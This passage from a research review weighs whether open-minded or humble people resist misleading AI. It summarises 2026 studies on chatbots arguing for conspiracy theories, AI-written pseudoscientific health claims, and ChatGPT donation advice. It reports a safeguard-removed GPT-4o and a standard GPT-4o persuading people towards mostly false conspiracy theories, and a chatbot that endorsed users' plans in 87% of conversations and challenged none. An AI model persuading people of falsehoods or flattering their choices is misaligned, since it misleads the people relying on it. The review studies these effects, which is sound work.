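One of the newer experiments in *Just the Facts* used a design that could help to separate these accounts. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments. That version lowered belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version, so on average people responded mostly to evidence. If high scorers are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, the gap between the two versions should be wider for them. But the participants did not fill in an AOT scale.

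### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. The researchers told participants afterwards if the chatbot had misled them. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

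| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot | Arguing against | Arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Second | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Third | 818 | Standard GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the average participant hardly distinguished good arguments from bad. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as slightly stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). Misleading people was much harder in the third experiment because the chatbot was restricted, not because participants were better at judging its arguments. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

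The larger changes in belief gave some signs that people were distinguishing true claims from false ones. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When another chatbot rebutted the false claims to people who had been misled, their belief fell by 19 points on average, to below where it had started.

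Measuring AOT before such conversations would test the two predictions directly. Assuming AOT has the same strength here as in the 2024 data, someone one standard deviation above average in AOT would shift about 17 points towards the theory in the first experiment if open-minded people are easier to move, and might shift about 10 points if they are better at sorting. The average shift was 13.6 points.

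Telling these apart would not take a very large study. Judging by the published confidence interval, belief changes among people who heard the case for a theory had a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, so a difference of 3.7 points per standard deviation of AOT corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Detecting that correlation with 80% power takes around 170 people in the misleading condition, and the first experiment had roughly 550. If the real effect were half as large, detecting it would take nearly 700 people.

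### Humility and false health claims

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) measured a related trait, intellectual humility, by giving 99 students in Lublin, Poland, nine items on how fallible they consider their own views about health. Each student then read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. One conversation was accurate. Another contained unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The most extreme one claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign nerve pathways.

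| Conversation | Average credibility | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 |

Humbler students found the false claims less credible than other students did and the accurate ones about as credible, which would be expected if they were better at telling true claims from false ones. A habit of agreeing with everything can't be the cause, since it would raise both humility and credibility ratings.

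With only 33 students per conversation, though, the evidence for a difference between the correlations is weak. The confidence interval for the accurate conversation runs from −0.38 to 0.31, so humbler students may have doubted accurate advice almost as much as moderately pseudoscientific advice. Comparing the accurate conversation's correlation directly with the others gives p = 0.074 for the strongly pseudoscientific conversation and about 0.15 for the moderately pseudoscientific one.

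Rządeczka and colleagues rely instead on a regression that combines the two false conversations, in which the interaction between humility and type of content is significant (p = 0.002). In that model, each extra point of humility is associated with a 1.58-point drop in the credibility of false content relative to accurate content. The correlations in the table and the spread of the ratings suggest a difference closer to 1.1. The two methods treat unusual scores differently, and humility scores bunched near the top of the scale, so a few students with unusually low scores may have strongly influenced the regression. The researchers call the result suggestive.

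The study also took each type of content from a single conversation, so anything peculiar to that text could explain the results. It did not measure scientific knowledge, and students who know more about health may both recognise nonsense and realise how much they don't know. The outcome was a rating, so the study did not measure reliance in the sense of following advice.

### Advice without a right answer

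Researchers learn little from even a suitable, well-timed AOT scale if the task can't measure good judgment. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants the full eight-item AOT-E, a scale about revising beliefs in line with evidence, before the main task. More than 400 of them then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

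People rated the chatbot as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They averaged £25.80 after a conversation with the chatbot, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. The paper does not report whether AOT-E scores predicted anything.

Even a clear AOT-E result would have been hard to interpret. Donation decisions have no correct answer, so the study could not test whether high scorers followed right advice more often than wrong advice. If they had changed their donations more, they could have been listening well or giving way easily. The chatbot also gave participants little reason to reconsider. It supported their intended action in 87% of conversations and openly challenged it in none, while human advisers supported it in 47%.

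Maier and colleagues asked participants for a first decision before each conversation with an adviser, so their data could be used to test whether high scorers moved further towards whatever amount the adviser suggested. That would measure how easily advice sways them, but not whether they change their decisions for good reasons.

### Which prediction the evidence favours

There is modest evidence that open-minded people change their minds more when an AI argues for something true. This evidence comes from one experiment that measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT) afterwards, and it does not show whether these people are good judges of evidence or just easily persuaded.

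None of these studies reports a result for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and misleading AI. The closest findings concern other traits, and they point towards better resistance. People high in need for cognition (NFC) gave way a little less often to a chatbot that was usually wrong when it disagreed with them, and humbler students found false health claims less credible. The humility result fits a better ability to tell true claims from false ones, but the study was very small. The NFC result fits general doubt just as well. Stanovich and Toplak found that people with high AOT scores rejected more false conspiracy claims without rejecting more true ones, which also suggests a better ability to tell them apart, though their study involved no adviser.

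Better sorting is therefore the more likely of the two predictions, at least for factual claims. These studies don't support the idea that open-minded people are easier to mislead, but none of them could have found this for AOT, because no study combined the scale with an AI that argued for falsehoods. It is a reasonable guess that open-minded people resist AI misinformation, but these studies haven't shown it.
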